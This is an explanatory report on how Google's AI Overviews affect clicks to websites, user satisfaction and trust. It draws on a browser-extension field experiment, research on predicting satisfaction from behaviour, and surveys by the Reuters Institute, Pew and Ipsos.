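Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by removing overviews for only some people. In January 2026 they began recruiting, through Prolific, Americans who used Google and the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. The 1,065 participants installed a browser extension and kept it for two weeks while searching as usual.

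The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted every overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
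| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% and made searches without a click 33% more common, an increase of 18 percentage points. These clicks exclude adverts but include links inside the overview. In searches with no overview to hide, the two groups behaved about the same, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. PPC Land reported that a revision in June put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%.

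Agarwal and Sen's study is much better evidence of cause than the panel study. The panel study also seems to have missed many clicks, since Agarwal and Sen recorded at least one click after half of the searches without an overview, compared with 15% in the panel study. They logged clicks as they happened, whereas the panel study matched addresses afterwards. But their participants were unusually active internet users and may have clicked more than most people.

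Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks per search were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without it. Hiding an overview lower down made no difference. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the lower ones may have appeared on searches where people were going to click anyway. The experiment on raw milk and fluoride assigned positions at random, and there position made only a modest difference to people's opinions.

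The 38% fall overstates websites' loss of visitors from Google, because only about 42% of the searches triggered an overview. Over all searches, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or about 19%. The loss also varies between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, and estimates that overviews reduced the English traffic by about 5%. Xu and colleagues cite a fall of about 15% from the same research, presumably from an earlier version.

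In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on pages with an overview, people clicked a cited source about 3 times per 100 overviews. If it means clicks on all results pages, they did so closer to 10 times per 100. Either rate would be low, though well above the 1% in the panel study.

### No gain in satisfaction

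After the two weeks, participants rated how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. The averages were 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 on all three, whether or not people had seen overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching.

Overviews could have helped or misled people without changing their ratings. They rated two weeks of Google as a whole, and more than half of their searches would not have had an overview anyway. Someone who saved ten seconds on each of 40 searches might not remember it when filling in the questionnaire. The published results also don't cover how long people took to find an answer or whether it was correct.

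The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Their average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.2, and many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the redirect. These results are weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode, but they show that the questionnaire could detect a change that people disliked.

### Three readers who don't click

Suppose three dog owners search for how long to keep a pet off grass after spraying weedkiller, and the overview wrongly says 24 hours. The first owner believes it and lets the dog out the next day. The second was only curious and has no weedkiller. The third doubts the answer and checks the label on the bottle. None of them clicks a link, so the browser records the same thing for all three.

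If the right answer had been 24 hours, the first owner would have been satisfied, with no reason to click. A satisfied reader and an over-trusting one can behave the same way, differing only in whether the answer they read was true. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to save the overview, check whether it was correct and find out what the person believed.

The field experiment helps narrow down the possible harm. Of every 100 searches with an overview, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and the overview added 18 more. If 9% of overviews were wrong, as in Oumi's test, then in one or two of those 18 searches the user would have seen a wrong answer instead of visiting a website. That isn't a count of people misled, because some would have doubted the answer and, without the overview, others would have opened a page that was also wrong. Users who would not have clicked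 anyway may also believe a false overview instead of reading a correct snippet.

Lost clicks are also a poor measure of trust. Hiding overviews added 0.28 clicks per search among people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools, and 0.15 among the others. It added 0.27 among people with high trust in AI information and 0.19 among those with low trust, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. People may skip the links because they are used to reading AI answers, however accurate they think those answers are.

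### Guessing satisfaction from behaviour

Search companies have long used clicks to judge whether people are satisfied. A visit of more than 30 seconds to a page usually counts as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that such a visit after an overview may mean that the overview left something out, or that it made the person curious to read more.

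Researchers collected 6,589 searches from the records of an unnamed search company, where a pop-up had asked users to rate the overview from 1 to 5. They also ran a laboratory study with 31 people. One user in the company's records searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. The user complained that the overview was too wordy, but one version of the researchers' model inferred from the second search that the overview had not covered what the user was looking for.

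On the company's searches, a simple rule based on clicks and repeat searches correlated at only 0.18 with the users' ratings. The researchers' best model, which interprets each action using the query and the overview, reached 0.46, but that still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

Wang and colleagues also tested automated scores for the overviews. Four scores for whether the text stuck to its sources had correlations of 0.03 to 0.08 with user satisfaction. Scores for whether the answer addressed the question correlated more strongly, at 0.23 to 0.32. Errors in the automated scoring weaken both sets of correlations, and people who answer pop-ups may not be typical users. Still, satisfaction seems to depend much more on whether an answer addresses the question than on whether it matches its sources, perhaps because users can see at a glance if an answer is relevant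 but would have to open the links to check it against its sources.

### Why 71% thumbs-up says little about accuracy

After Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. Microsoft admitted in the same post that Bing had trouble with questions that needed very recent data, such as live sports scores. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* repeated the figure. Neither post gives the number of people who rated an answer, or explains how Microsoft counted someone who liked some answers and disliked others.

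Even a complete set of ratings would not reflect errors that users don't notice. Suppose users notice one in five wrong answers and never give those a thumbs-up, but give a thumbs-up to 75% of all other answers. A search engine that is wrong 5% of the time would get a thumbs-up on about 74% of its answers, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would get 72%. Four times as many mistakes would lower the rating by only about two points, and a friendlier tone could easily make up the difference.

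### Half of users say they trust the answers

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States in June and July 2025. Across the six countries, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Of these people, 50% trusted such answers "strongly" or "somewhat", and between a quarter and a third neither trusted nor distrusted them.

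Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey of 5,153 American adults in August 2025. Among those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none.

The first figures look similar, but the Reuters Institute offered a neutral answer and Pew apparently did not, since its two groups add up to 99%. Pew's 46% therefore probably includes many people with no firm view. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov fills quotas from people who have signed up for surveys, so Pew's sample is probably more representative of Americans.

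Neither survey shows that people trust these answers too much. Someone who has "some" trust in a system that is right nine times out of ten may be judging it sensibly. The danger is that they trust the wrong answer as much as the nine right ones, and a survey question about AI summaries in general can't measure that.

### People say they check more than they do

The Reuters Institute also asked people who had seen AI answers how often they clicked the links in them. A third (33%) said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Even if "often" means only half the time and everyone else never clicks, this implies clicks on at least 16% of AI answers. The panel study recorded 1%, and the field experiment suggests between 3% and 10%.

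The Reuters Institute describes its results as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but they seem to match less closely than that. Some of the gap could be because surveys count people and browser records count searches. A person who searches 20 times a day and never clicks a source counts once in the survey but 600 times in a month of records. The survey also covered six countries, while both sets of records are American. But people probably also overstate how much they check, as they did in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where the researchers could compare what the same people said and did.

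People may also check an answer by searching again or going straight to a website they trust, and the panel study would have recorded either as something other than a click. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they did this, particularly for health and politics. One described going back after reading an AI response and checking "from another source".

Of the people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to check the answers, or may come to trust the answers because the links confirm them. It is also possible that people who distrust an overview skip it for the ordinary results, in which case clicking fewer of its links is not a sign of carelessness.

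A British survey by Ipsos for a publishers' association found a different pattern. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that about a third of users saw no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third saw no need if they completely trusted it. These results concern trust in the source, not in the AI, so both surveys could be right. A familiar name beside an overview may therefore discourage users from clicking to check whether the publisher wrote what the overview attributes to it.
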